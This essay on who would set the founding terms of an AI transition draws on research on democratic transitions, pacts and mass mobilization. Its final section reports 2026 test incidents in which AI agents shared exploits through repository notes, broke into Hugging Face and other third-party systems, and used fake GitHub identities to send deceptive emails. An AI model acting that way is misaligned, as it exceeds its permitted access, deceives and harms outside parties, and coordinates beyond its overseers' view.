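# Who would negotiate the founding terms of an AI transition, and could publics force their way in?

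## What would the founding terms of an AI transition be?

An AI transition is the period in which AI systems take over much of the work, research and enforcement that people now do. How long it would last and how far it would go are uncertain, but some early rules will govern who controls advanced AI, how fast companies build it, who gains from it and how the rules themselves can be changed. These rules are the transition's founding terms. A legislature may write them, a few executives and officials may agree on them in a meeting, or a company may set them by acting first if nobody objects in time.

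Political scientists have studied a similar problem in transitions from dictatorship. In 1979 Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter began a project comparing how dictatorships in southern Europe and Latin America gave way to other kinds of government. Their *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986) defined a transition as "the interval between one political regime and another". They observed that political actors fight over the rules during this interval because the rules will determine who is likely to win later and even who may compete. Building on this, Schiemann (2005) asked which rules determine the winners and what determines who prevails in the struggle to set those rules. Both questions also apply to AI.

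### Pacts and the words around them

One way to settle the rules is a pact, which O'Donnell and Schmitter defined as an explicit "agreement among a select set of actors" that sets or resets the "rules governing the exercise of power" and in which the parties guarantee each other's "vital interests". They added that the parties do not always explain or justify the agreement in public.

The select set is small, and its members usually represent groups that already hold power, such as an army, a party or a business association. They negotiate because none of them can impose its preferred solution or do without the others.

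The guarantees are promises by each party not to use its power to hurt the others, or not to use it fully. In the bargain that O'Donnell and Schmitter sketched for a military government, a ruling general restores basic rights and tolerates some criticism. In exchange, moderate opponents agree not to cause disruption, rush their claim to govern, or punish officers for past abuses. Pacts also typically forbid the parties from appealing to outsiders (the military or the masses), and often commit them to settling the next dispute with another pact.

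*The Legacy of Transitions* (Encarnación, 2003) describes private dinners between members of Spain's retreating Franco regime and its historic opponents. These "restaurant agreements" and other bargains among leaders had largely determined the form of the new institutions before the first democratic election after Franco, in 1977.

The diners were excluding mobilization, which is collective action by many people outside government, such as strikes, protests and mass campaigns. Mobilization can wreck a pact, but it can also be the reason powerful people want one.

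A critical juncture is a period in which choices matter more than usual. Collier and Collier (1991), in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, treated such junctures as periods of significant change. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, objected that change need not follow, since the old arrangement sometimes comes back. They defined a juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than before or after to affect the outcome. A decade can count as short if its effects last a century. A period can also be critical for one institution and ordinary for another, so the same few months might decide who may inspect AI models and leave labor law unchanged. According to Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, all the definitions share an interest in concentrated events of the distant past that shaped much later outcomes. The label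 is therefore awkward for the present, because an observer can see that choices are open now but not how long their effects will last.

A commitment problem arises when nobody believes a promise because whoever makes it will later be able to break it and gain from doing so. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) explains that rulers who promise reform have reason to go back on it while they keep power, and that reformers who promise to compensate the rulers have no reason to pay once the rulers have left. Both problems apply to AI. A developer that offers displaced workers a share of future profits may need those workers much less when payment falls due. A government that shields a company from lawsuits in return for letting inspectors in cannot bind the next elected legislature.

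### What the terms would have to settle

The first term is the pace of development, including the option of not building at all. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) complained that the public debate had dealt only with guardrails and skipped the prior question of whether democratic publics want artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. They wrote that the choice lay with "a few people at very few companies" and called this self-evidently undemocratic.

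"Self-evidently" is too quick, because companies have introduced most new technologies without a vote, and an elected legislature that leaves them alone has arguably made a decision. The argument also requires that AGI would reshape everyone's life more than any earlier invention, and that the public could refuse it. Lazar and Pascal hold the first premise, and for the second they pointed to human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop a technology. That precedent is weaker than it looks because, by their own count, five of the world's seven most valuable companies were pursuing AGI, and cloning never had backers like that. Short of a ban, terms on pace could cap the computing power used to train a model or require a halt when a model crosses some danger threshold. They could also leave the pace to competition.

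The next term is control, meaning who may give advanced systems orders and for which uses. Military and police uses matter most because they involve the state's power to coerce. The terms could ban some of them, require a named person to authorize each one, or let a developer refuse a government customer. Lazar and Pascal point out that decades of research on automation have shown that people do badly when they must oversee an automated process and step in at the critical moment, so a rule that systems be "controllable" achieves little unless it also specifies who must control them and obliges them to do so. They also distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A company that invites public comment still decides which questions are open to comment.

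The founding terms would include how to divide the gains, through taxes, wages, ownership stakes and cheap access to AI systems, and the losses, such as jobs that disappear. Lazar and Pascal favored a "public option", a well-funded public developer working alongside the private ones, which would change both how gains and losses are divided and who controls the systems.

Inspection terms settle who may examine models, training runs and data centers, and how much inspectors may publish. Liability terms settle who pays when a system causes harm. The two belong together because a court can hardly assign blame without the records that inspectors would see.

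The last term is the rule for amending the others, and it probably matters more than they do. Everyone writing the early terms will be guessing about the technology. If the terms are easy to amend, bad guesses can be corrected, but a party that has grown stronger can also reopen the terms that protect weaker parties. Publics therefore do not always gain from easy amendment.

Any of these terms can take one of four legal forms, and the form affects how much it is worth.

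| Form | Whom it binds | What follows a breach | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private contract | The parties that sign | A lawsuit between them | The parties, by consent |
| Voluntary accord | Nobody in law | Bad publicity, or the sponsor's displeasure | Any signatory, by walking away |
| Statute | Everyone in the jurisdiction | Fines, injunctions or prosecution | A later legislature, or a higher level of government |
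| Treaty | The states that ratify it | Pressure or retaliation from other states | The member states, usually together |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Terms can also change form. O'Donnell and Schmitter noted that the parties to a pact often regard it as a stopgap, and that parts of it later become constitutional or statute law while others survive as the working habits of agencies and political parties. In the United States, the level of government also matters because a federal law can preempt state laws on the same subject, so a weak federal statute may leave a public with less than it had under state law.

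### What a better fallback is worth

How good a deal each party gets depends on its fallback, which is what it would have without a deal. Leverage is the ability to worsen another party's fallback or improve one's own. In the simplest version of John Nash's bargaining theory, each side gets its fallback plus half of whatever the agreement adds.

Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, wants to build a data center and needs the consent of the public in the region. The project is worth 100 to the two of them together. If talks fail, the developer builds elsewhere and gets 40, and the public uses the land and electricity for something else and gets 20. An agreement therefore adds 40 to the 60 they would get in total without one. They split that 40 equally, so the developer ends with 60 and the public with 40.

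Now suppose that other regions close their sites too. The project is still worth 100 and the public's fallback is still 20, but the developer can get only 10 without a deal. An agreement now adds 70, and each side takes 35, so the developer ends with 45 and the public with 55. The public gains 15 because other regions closed their sites.

In general, if the project is worth $V$, the developer's fallback is $d$ and the public's is $p$, the developer receives $(V + d - p)/2$. Lowering the developer's fallback by one unit moves half a unit to the public, and so does raising the public's fallback by one unit. Raising the public's fallback from 20 to 50 would have produced the same split as the closures, with 45 for the developer and 55 for the public. But if talks collapse, the parties have a combined 30 after the closures and 90 with the better public fallback. Leverage gained by damaging the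 other side's fallback therefore leaves the parties with less in total when there is no agreement. If the fallbacks together exceed the value of the project, say because another region offers the developer 85, there is no deal because no split could match both fallbacks.

This arithmetic simplifies real negotiation. It assumes an even split and treats "the public" as one party, when it is many people whose fallbacks differ. Someone living next to the site has different stakes from someone who would only share in the tax revenue. O'Donnell and Schmitter also thought that most of the usual actors are divided and hesitant about their own interests at the crucial moments of a transition. If so, they may not know their fallbacks either.

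A bigger problem is that the split depends on both sides honoring it. The prize committee built a small model of what happens when they may not. In the model, an elite rules the masses, and each person's assets earn more in the open economy than in an informal sector, where the elite can tax only part of the return. As an invented example, suppose the assets earn 10 in the open economy and 8 in the informal sector, and the elite can take half of the informal return.

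Under elite rule, the masses expect to lose everything they earn in the open, so they hide their assets and keep 4 each. They can also revolt. In the model, a revolt always succeeds but destroys some of the wealth. If it destroys 40 percent, everyone is left with 6, which is more than 4, so the threat of revolt is believable. The elite can avoid a revolt by extending the vote. The masses then abolish the tax, everybody invests in the open, and everybody earns 10. The elite prefer 10 to 6, so they give up power.

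If promises are enforceable, the two groups bargain with revolt as the fallback and split the gain from avoiding it equally. When the masses make up four-fifths of the population, the committee's formulas leave each of them with 8.5 and each member of the elite with 16. The elite in this model then never democratize, because they can always avoid a revolt by giving up less than democracy would take from them. Extending the vote is the only offer anyone believes when promises can't be enforced.

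In an AI transition, the payment would correspond to a dividend from AI profits, and the vote to a share in the power to amend the terms. The model implies that a public gets a share in that power when it poses a real threat and nobody trusts the promise of a dividend. The model makes strong assumptions, especially that a revolt is certain to succeed. In a democracy the threat would instead be a strike or a lost election, but the argument requires only that the threat be credible and damaging.

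The terms a public seeks may also depend on how long it can stay organized. In *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, Acemoglu (2026) lets the cost of revolt vary with citizens' ability to organize, so a promise to redistribute may not survive a change of circumstances. A public that can organize only occasionally therefore has reason to ask for something permanent while it can, though one that stays organized may not need to. The committee used similar reasoning to explain why Germany created a welfare state in the 1880s without extending the vote. Where the poor pose a frequent threat, the rulers' promise to keep paying becomes credible.

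### Where the comparison with democratic transitions is weak

O'Donnell and Schmitter said they had no theory to test and offered only "pieces of a map". They did not think every transition needs a pact. Incumbents with enough cohesion and resources can dictate the new rules, and their opponents must then accept them or risk exclusion. That could happen with AI as well. The AI case also differs from theirs in ways that would change the purpose of a bargain.

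An AI transition has no outgoing regime. In O'Donnell and Schmitter's account, a transition starts when authoritarian rulers begin to loosen their own rules, and it ends when a new regime is in place. The generals who bargained were mostly looking for a safe way out. Frontier developers and compute holders (the companies and states that control the chips, data centers and electricity that the models run on) are gaining power and want to keep going. A guarantee can persuade a general to leave once, but it would have to persuade a developer to hold back again and again, which makes the commitment problem worse.

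An AI transition also has no single founding moment. O'Donnell and Schmitter distinguished military, political and economic moments, each possibly with its own pact, and warned that these overlap in practice. But the countries they studied had a first free election or a new constitution that everyone could recognize as the start. Founding terms for AI may accumulate in procurement contracts, state laws and company policies, with no single date when a public would know to get involved.

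In his foreword to O'Donnell and Schmitter's book, Abraham Lowenthal reported that the dominant influences had been national in every case the project studied. An AI transition, by contrast, involves several states. A strict rule in one country can send an AI developer to another, where people in the first country have no vote. A government may also refuse to slow down because it does not believe that a rival will.

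Some of the states involved in an AI transition already hold competitive elections, which Spaniards did not have in 1975. Spain's leaders could settle the outline of the new order before anyone voted on it. American officials who sign an agreement on AI face voters on a fixed calendar, while China's leaders face no competitive national election. Publics in democracies can therefore use elections to try to influence the terms, but they lack a demand as simple as the Spaniards' demand for the right to vote.

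## In past transitions to democracy, who decided the terms: leaders at the table or people in the streets?

Spain is political scientists' standard example of a transition that leaders settled among themselves, and Portugal is the opposite case. Officers overthrew the Portuguese dictatorship in 1974, and strikers, neighborhood groups and crowds then pushed the change well beyond a loosening of the old rules. Munck and Leff point out in *Modes of Transition and Democratization* that this contrast shaped the early research, which sorted transitions by how much control the outgoing rulers kept. In *How Countries Democratize*, Huntington counted more than thirty countries in what he called the third wave, the moves from authoritarian to democratic government between 1974 and 1990. Most of these transitions involved both leaders and crowds, so scholars disagree over which of the two forced the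 opening and which set the terms.

### The case for a deal among leaders

Researchers in the 1980s judged a transition mainly by whether the new democracy survived. In a talk printed in the National Research Council's *Getting to Democracy* (1991), the political scientist Terry Karl said the question at the time was whether the new democracies would last. Many earlier ones had ended in a coup, so much of the advice was about how to avoid provoking one.

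O'Donnell and Schmitter divided a dictatorship's supporters into hard-liners, who want to keep it as it is, and soft-liners, who are willing to loosen it. The soft-liners need someone in the opposition to deal with, and the opposition can offer them restraint. O'Donnell and Schmitter compared the process to a chess game in which nobody may take the king, meaning the property rights of the owning classes, or hem in the queen, meaning the armed forces. Parties of the left had to accept both limits or be shut out. The two even thought that the first free election should not represent voters too accurately. Right-wing parties had to win enough seats to keep taking part, if necessary through rules that favored rural districts. O'Donnell and Schmitter admitted that this observation was "occasionally immoral".

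Their evidence was suggestive at best. They wrote that every Latin American democracy founded without a pact, except Costa Rica's, had fallen to an authoritarian takeover, while the pacted ones in Venezuela and Colombia had lasted, though with serious social harm. This evidence came from only a handful of countries in one region. Their southern European cases already fit the argument poorly, since Portugal had the most turbulent transition in the project and still reached full democracy about as fast as Spain.

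Karl's *Dilemmas of Democratization in Latin America* (1990) classifies transitions by whether elites or masses had the upper hand and whether they relied on compromise or force. The four types are pact (elites compromise with each other), imposition (elites use force to install a new regime from above), reform (masses compromise) and revolution (masses use force). Karl concluded that no stable democracy had yet come out of a transition in which mass actors gained control, even briefly, over the traditional ruling classes. Reform from below tended to provoke the upper classes into overthrowing it, and revolutions such as Mexico's produced durable one-party rule.

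Michael Burton and John Higley had looked for the same pattern over a longer period in *Elite Settlements* (1987). They found it in England in 1688–89, Sweden in 1809, and Colombia and Venezuela in the late 1950s. In each case, leaders who had recently fought a costly and inconclusive conflict negotiated quickly and mostly in private, and afterwards treated each other as rivals rather than enemies. In this account, the public are mainly followers whom the leaders can bring along. But Burton and Higley started from settlements that worked, so they left out the many private bargains that fell apart within a year, which historians don't call settlements.

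### Why moderation might be necessary

The most careful argument for moderation is a small game in Adam Przeworski's *Democracy and the Market* (1991). Its four groups are the hardliners and reformers inside the regime and the moderates and radicals outside it. Only the reformers and the moderates have a real choice. Reformers can stay with the hardliners or break with them and work with the opposition. Moderates can side with the radicals or with the reformers. Each cell in the table gives the reformers' ranking of that outcome, then the moderates', with 4 as the best.

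| | Moderates side with radicals | Moderates side with reformers |
|---|---|---|
| **Reformers stay with hardliners** | The dictatorship survives unchanged (2, 1) | The dictatorship survives and makes concessions (4, 2) |
| **Reformers break with hardliners** | Democracy with no guarantees for the old regime (1, 4) | Democracy with guarantees for the old regime (3, 3) |

Reformers do better by staying with the hardliners whatever the moderates do, since their payoff is 2 rather than 1 in one case and 4 rather than 3 in the other. The moderates can foresee this, so they accept the concessions, which they prefer to nothing. The dictatorship survives in a slightly milder form, and the country does not become a democracy.

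Suppose now that the reformers believe they could do well in elections if they had guarantees, such as reserved seats or an independent army. They then rank democracy with guarantees at 4 and concessions at 3. A deal still fails, because once the reformers break with the hardliners, the moderates do best by joining the radicals to get democracy without guarantees. That is the reformers' worst outcome, and since they can foresee it, they stay with the hardliners. This is a commitment problem. Reformers and moderates both prefer democracy with guarantees to what they actually get, but the moderates cannot commit in advance to honoring the guarantees.

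Two changes could save the deal, according to graduate students' notes on the chapter at Wikisum. The radicals might become less radical and accept a limited democracy for now, which would make the reformers' worst outcome less frightening. Or the moderates might come to fear the radicals more than they fear the reformers, and so want the guarantees themselves and be trusted to honor them. Neither solution is very stable, because a democratic majority can undo the guarantees later, and an army that knows this has a reason to act early.

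Przeworski had been working toward this for a decade. His working paper *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* classified the same groups by their attitude to risk. Hard-liners and maximalists pay little attention to risk, while soft-liners and moderates avoid it. He also argued that a member's gain from leaving the ruling bloc depends on how many others leave, and that liberalization succeeds only if enough do. A general who would join a majority of reformers may therefore be unwilling to be one of three.

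This is a good argument for moderation, but it assumes an opposition that could cause disruption if it chose to. Otherwise, reformers would have no need to offer it guarantees. The game takes the radicals' strength as given, but the case for pressure from below is largely about where that strength comes from.

### The case for pressure from below

Scholars dispute even the Spanish example. O'Donnell and Schmitter found little sign in Spain of a popular upsurge, their term for the moment when unions, religious groups, neighborhood movements and professional associations come together as "the people". Ruth Berins Collier and James Mahoney disagreed about labor's role in *Adding Collective Actors to Collective Outcomes* (1997). They argued that strikes in the mid-1970s had wrecked the Franco regime's attempts to reform itself on its own terms before leaders began negotiating. They made a similar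 case for Peru and Argentina, where union-led protest pushed military rulers toward giving up power. In Brazil and Uruguay, the rulers had already started a controlled opening, which the unions widened. Brazilian strikers went on to help found the Workers' Party.

Collier's later book, *Paths toward Democracy* (1999), is more persuasive because she did not find that labor was important in every transition. She compared these cases with the older democracies of western Europe and concluded that writers had often exaggerated workers' role in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and underrated it in the 1970s and 1980s.

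In *Myths of Moderation* (1997), Nancy Bermeo disputes the thesis that radical demands and disorder frighten elites out of democracy. Portugal became a democracy even though workers occupied factories and farms and the state nationalized the banks. Spain did too, although strikes continued through the transition and Basque separatists killed more people during it than they had before. Bermeo argues that elites look ahead to the election and will tolerate a great deal of disorder if they expect parties they can live with to win. In Portugal's first free election, in 1975, the Communists came a distant third. On this view, what matters is how moderate the voters are, so a movement doesn't need to end its protests to reassure its opponents.

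The two camps were closer than later summaries suggest. O'Donnell and Schmitter thought that a popular upsurge pushes a transition "further than it would otherwise have gone" and that democracies founded without one keep more pockets of privilege. They also described opponents who agree among themselves not to make a pact too early (*el pacto de no pactar*) and hold out until the rulers lift restrictions that would make the new system undemocratic. That can work if the holdouts have enough electoral support that an election without them would lack credibility. But O'Donnell and Schmitter thought upsurges were always short-lived, because exhaustion, selective repression and quarrels over policy break them up and many participants end up disillusioned.

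They also thought that an upsurge raises the risk of a coup, but that the risk falls when crowds are so large that officers hesitate to start a civil war. A movement therefore seems safest when it is either quiet or very large, which leaves the practical advice rather unclear.

### How unrest changed what South African and Salvadoran elites wanted

The SSRC's *Democratization Revisited* observes that a dictatorship can go on for years with both sides wanting to rule by force, until something changes the payoffs and a compromise "suddenly becomes possible". In *Forging Democracy from Below*, Wood (2000) gives the fullest account of how this can happen, based on interviews with insurgents and members of the elite in South Africa and El Salvador and an analysis of both countries' economic statistics.

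Wood first explains why the rich in South Africa and El Salvador opposed democracy so stubbornly. In an "oligarchic society," as she calls it, employers earn more than they would in an ordinary labor market because the state coerces workers for them. South African law made black workers carry passes, and an employer who fired a worker for union activity could have that worker sent away from the city. In El Salvador, death squads linked to the security forces tortured and killed labor organizers. Elites in most unequal countries fear that a democracy will tax them. In these two countries they also feared that it would end the system that produced their income, so economic elites (those who own the farms, mines and factories) firmly supported regime elites (those who hold state office).

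In Wood's account, poor people organize, and the state can contain them militarily but cannot make them stop. Because the unrest continues, the movement's leaders become what she calls an "insurgent counter-elite", and nobody can end the conflict without them. Meanwhile, strikes, boycotts, sabotage, sanctions and the cost of repression reduce profits. Eventually, much of the economic elite decides that it would do better under a negotiated democracy than under continued coercion, and presses the government to talk. This strengthens the officials who were already willing to compromise. In *An Insurgent Path to Democracy*, Wood added that mobilization had also forced the initial loosening of the regime, so it was not just a response to an opening that rulers had chosen to make.

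The logic fits in one line. Let $C$ be what the economic elite earns under coercion in quiet times, $L$ the loss that unrest causes and $D$ what the elite expects to earn under democracy. It presses for a settlement when

$$C - L < D.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the elite gets $C = 100$ from holding out when there is no unrest and $D = 60$ from conceding. If unrest reduces its payoff by 20, it still gets 80 and holds out. It concedes once the loss $L$ exceeds 40. If the opposition promises to leave private property alone and the elite believes it, $D$ might rise to 75, and any loss over 25 would then be enough. Pressure raises $L$ and moderation raises $D$, so both make the elite more willing to concede, and a movement that can offer some moderation needs less disruption. I think this is the most sensible way to read the moderation debate, and it matches what happened in both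 countries.

In South Africa, black workers struck on an unprecedented scale in the early 1970s, and protest spread through the townships after police shot schoolchildren in Soweto in 1976. The government tried reforms short of universal suffrage, and unionists used them to build a militant movement with political as well as economic demands. Township residents rose up again from mid-1984 to mid-1986, and the government ended the uprising only by declaring a severe state of emergency and arresting tens of thousands of activists. The repression led to tighter international sanctions. Business executives and Afrikaner intellectuals then made their own contacts with the banned African National Congress (ANC), while the government seemed to have no solution. President F. W. de Klerk released Nelson Mandela and legalized the ANC in 1990, and the first election open to all South Africans followed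 in April 1994.

El Salvador reached democracy through a civil war, in which guerrillas with wide peasant support fought the army to a stalemate. Wood describes how the guerrillas still had leverage after the peace agreement was signed in January 1992. Thirteen days later, government forces arrested leaders of a peasant cooperative that had occupied a large coastal estate, the Hacienda California. Guerrilla commanders responded by slowing the movement of their troops to the cease-fire zones. The government released the prisoners and suspended further evictions. Two years later, members of the cooperative voted in the country's first inclusive election.

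People in the streets and fields decided that there would be negotiations, and largely who would sit across from the government. Leaders then decided the terms. The insurgents accepted a market economy in exchange for political inclusion, and economic elites accepted elections in exchange for constitutional protection of the existing distribution of wealth. This fits O'Donnell and Schmitter's argument that transitions to democracy leave property rights intact. Ansell and Samuels (2018) argue that, whatever a country's level of inequality, economic elites often succeed in designing democratic institutions in their own interest, even where other groups take part in the design.

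Wood's account has weak points. It rests on two countries that she chose because both had insurgency and democracy, so it can show how the mechanism works but not how often it operates. Outsiders also mattered a great deal. The United Nations and the United States helped bring the Salvadoran parties to a deal, financial sanctions contributed to the squeeze on South African profits, and the collapse of communism made the ANC look less dangerous to its opponents. Her economic claim has some independent support. *Distribution, investment, and employment in South Africa* (Heintz, 2000) estimated that the rate of profit, economic growth and the degree of social and political conflict had strong effects on investment there.

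The mechanism also depends on each side needing the other. Wood argues that these wars were easier to settle than most because landowners and businesses needed the labor of the people they were fighting, so peace would restore income to both sides. Without that interdependence, the other side loses nothing from a strike and gains nothing from a settlement.

### What the cross-national counts show

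Case studies can't show whether South Africa was typical, so Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, built a dataset of transitions to democracy, and reversals of it, between 1980 and 2000. They wanted to test theories like the one in Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (1999), where the threat of revolt may force an elite to democratize, as in the prize committee's model. They read the history of each case and counted it as distributive if disadvantaged groups had mobilized behind demands that threatened the rulers, and the rising cost of repression seemed to have led them to give way.

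Just over half of the transitions met that standard, which partly supports both camps. Mass pressure over who gets what was far too common for bargaining among leaders to explain democratization by itself. But in nearly half of the cases that pressure was absent or unimportant, and rulers left because of splits in their own ranks, pressure from abroad or some other reason. Haggard and Kaufman also found that a substantial number of the distributive transitions took place in very unequal countries, which the theories did not predict. Fewer than a third of the reversals came from conflict between elites and masses, so the standard fear that popular demands will frighten the rich into a coup fits only a minority of breakdowns.

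The weakness is in the coding, because someone has to judge from a messy history whether protest pushed the rulers to leave or merely happened while they were leaving. Another reader could code several cases differently, enough to turn "just over half" into just under half.

Whether a democracy lasts is a separate matter. In *Democratization During the Third Wave*, a later review of this research, Haggard and Kaufman note that as the number of democracies rose, a small but steady stream of countries returned to authoritarian rule. Huntington had written in 1984 that mass movements had seldom if ever founded lasting democracies. In *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (2018), Mohammad Ali Kadivar studied 112 young democracies in 80 countries using survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of breakdown changes over time. He found that the longer unarmed mobilization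 had gone on before a transition, the more likely the democracy was to survive.

Kadivar draws his explanation from a case study of South Africa. A protest movement needs more than enthusiasm to last for years, so it builds an organization. After the transition, that organization supplies leaders for the new government, ties them to their supporters and gives citizens a way to check them. This fits badly with O'Donnell and Schmitter's account of an upsurge that always burns out, but they may simply have been looking at a different kind of protest, closer to a few weeks of crowds after a dictator weakens than to a decade of union meetings. Kadivar's sample includes only countries that became democracies, so it leaves out long struggles that ended in defeat. His result is therefore evidence about what happens after a movement wins, but not about how likely it is to win.

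*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, is the usual source on campaigns' chances of winning. It covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or gain independence for a territory. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its full stated goal soon after its peak and had a discernible effect on the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan attributed much of the gap to the larger size of nonviolent campaigns. More people can join a boycott than a guerrilla army, and a large and varied movement is more likely to have relatives and friends among the police and officials the government depends on.

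Critics fairly object that groups choose their methods, and people often take up arms because peaceful protest has already failed or looks hopeless. Some of the gap between violent and nonviolent campaigns would then reflect harder opponents. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to control for the type of regime and its strength, but no control captures everything organizers know about the local police. The data also probably omit small protests that the authorities crushed early, because a campaign needed at least a thousand participants to be included.

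### The 3.5 percent figure

In a 2013 talk drawing on the same data, Chenoweth said that no campaign had failed once 3.5 percent of the population was actively taking part at its peak. Activists now repeat this as a rule. In the United States, 3.5 percent would be about 12 million people.

Chenoweth has since qualified the 3.5 percent rule, notably in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020). With more data, two campaigns turned out to have reached the threshold and failed, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in the years after 2011. The figure also describes past campaigns, at a time when nobody was aiming for it. A movement that gathers 3.5 percent for one afternoon because its organizers have read about the rule may lack the organization that movements of that size used to need. Many campaigns succeeded with fewer people, and very few ever got that big, so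 the original finding that none failed rested on a small number of cases.

The campaigns in the data sought to bring down a government or win independence. The data do not cover campaigns for a particular law or regulation, which a government can refuse without risking its existence or accept without losing much. The figure was not measured on fights over the founding terms of an AI transition, so it can't be assumed to hold for them.

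Success has also become rarer. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, and about 8 percent of violent ones. Both rates were lower than before, though nonviolent campaigns kept their advantage. Average peak participation had also fallen, from about 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent. Chenoweth suggested that movements had come to rely on street demonstrations, which are easier to organize online, and less on strikes and other forms of noncooperation that hurt the other side. Governments had also learned how to respond. These explanations are plausible, though a decade is a short period and some campaigns were still under way when Chenoweth counted.

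### Weak regimes and balanced forces

Protests and pacts do not happen at random, which complicates all of these comparisons. O'Donnell and Schmitter observed that a popular upsurge is more likely when people see signs that the rulers are weaker than they had seemed. If so, a regime's weakness produces both the protests and the transition, and comparing countries with and without protests will overstate the protests' effect.

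This objection is a serious problem for any claim that a big demonstration brought down a government within weeks. It is less serious for Kadivar's findings, because a regime that faces ten years of protest before it yields was not especially weak when the protest began. South Africa's government, for example, was in no danger of collapse in 1976. But the length of a protest movement might instead reflect something that existed from the start, such as strong unions or churches, which would help the movement persist and also help a democracy survive. Kadivar would presumably reply that organizations grow during the struggle, as South Africa's unions did. I can't see how his statistics alone would separate the two explanations.

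The evidence on pacts also has a selection problem. A pact may simply reflect a balance of forces that would have favored compromise anyway. Researchers have also looked mostly at the pacts that worked, which partly explains why the case for pacts looks strong. *Preconditions for pacted transitions from authoritarian rule* notes that scholars have paid far less attention to attempts that broke down, some of them in violence, or to apparently successful pacts that changed the leaders without bringing democracy.

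The postcommunist countries are a harder test because so many regimes there faced the same choice at about the same time. Michael McFaul's *The Fourth Wave* found that democracy emerged where democrats had a decisive advantage, and dictatorship where the old rulers did. Where power was roughly equal, the result was long confrontation instead of the pact that earlier theory predicted. Checks and balances appeared only when democrats who had already won chose to write them.

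Przeworski's account of what happens after a regime collapses suggests why an even balance of power might turn out so differently in different places. According to Wikisum's summary, the outcome also depends on whether the parties know the balance. If everyone knows that one side is stronger, that side writes rules in its own favor. If everyone knows that the sides are even, they may fight, or set up a temporary arrangement that may not hold. If nobody knows who is stronger, each party has a reason to protect the minority, since it may end up in the minority itself. Przeworski expected this last situation to produce the most stable institutions. His account would also suggest that strong parties will agree to fair rules only early on, before an election or a few years of experience shows them where they stand.

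### The stage at which the public comes in

Constitutions are the clearest example of founding terms. In *When Talk Trumps Text* (2015), Todd Eisenstadt, Carl LeVan and Tofigh Maboudi studied when, and not only whether, the public took part in making 138 new constitutions in 118 countries between 1974 and 2011. The level of democracy rose in 62 countries after a new constitution and fell or stayed the same in 70.

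The study divided the making of each constitution into three stages: convening the process and drafting a text, debating it, and ratifying it, sometimes by referendum. It classified each stage by whether leaders had imposed the result, the public had taken a real part, or the process had mixed the two. More participation overall went with more democracy afterwards, and participation in the first stage had a much larger effect than participation later. A referendum at the end did not make up for a draft that a few people had written on their own.

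Whoever convenes the process decides who has a seat and which subjects are open, and whoever writes the draft decides what everyone else will argue about. Voters in a referendum can only accept or reject the whole package, and rejecting it often means keeping the old regime's constitution. Dictators also hold referendums, and many have won them by implausible margins.

The same selection problem applies here, perhaps in its worst form. A government that lets citizens in at the start probably either already intended to share power or had been weakened too much by a movement to refuse. Either condition would lead to more democracy later, whatever the drafting procedure. The coding is also coarse, since a mixed process could mean an elected assembly with real authority or a ruling party that invited some friendly associations. I would therefore treat the finding as good evidence that late participation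 is a poor substitute for early participation, but as weaker evidence that early participation by itself causes democracy.

In South Africa, party negotiators constrained the final constitution, but an elected assembly wrote it. The interim constitution that the parties negotiated in 1993 contained 34 principles that the final text had to respect. Voters then elected the assembly, which invited public submissions on a large scale. When the assembly produced a text in 1996, the Constitutional Court sent it back because parts of it did not comply with the principles.

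## Who has negotiated the agreements on advanced AI so far?

The main American agreements on advanced AI in 2026 came from much smaller groups than South Africa's elected assembly. In August, officials and a few companies agreed on a federal framework for testing new models. On 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue on AI with China. Four days later, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all artificial intelligence.

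### The break-ins of summer 2026

Much of the pressure for an agreement came from the behavior of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had accessed other organizations' systems without permission during testing.

OpenAI's case was the most elaborate. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes a conference talk in which two OpenAI researchers traced it to early May. Agents struggling with security tasks in a test of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. In July, agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and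 datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

In Meta's case, a contractor called Irregular misconfigured a security test, which gave the model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet. The model found a vulnerability in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorized changes. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and then entered third-party systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

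Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its own evaluations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. It said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviors.

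All of these incidents happened in tests, some because someone set up a test badly, so they are weaker evidence about what models would do in ordinary use. But this does little to excuse the companies, since they and their contractors had built most of the tests and could not contain them.

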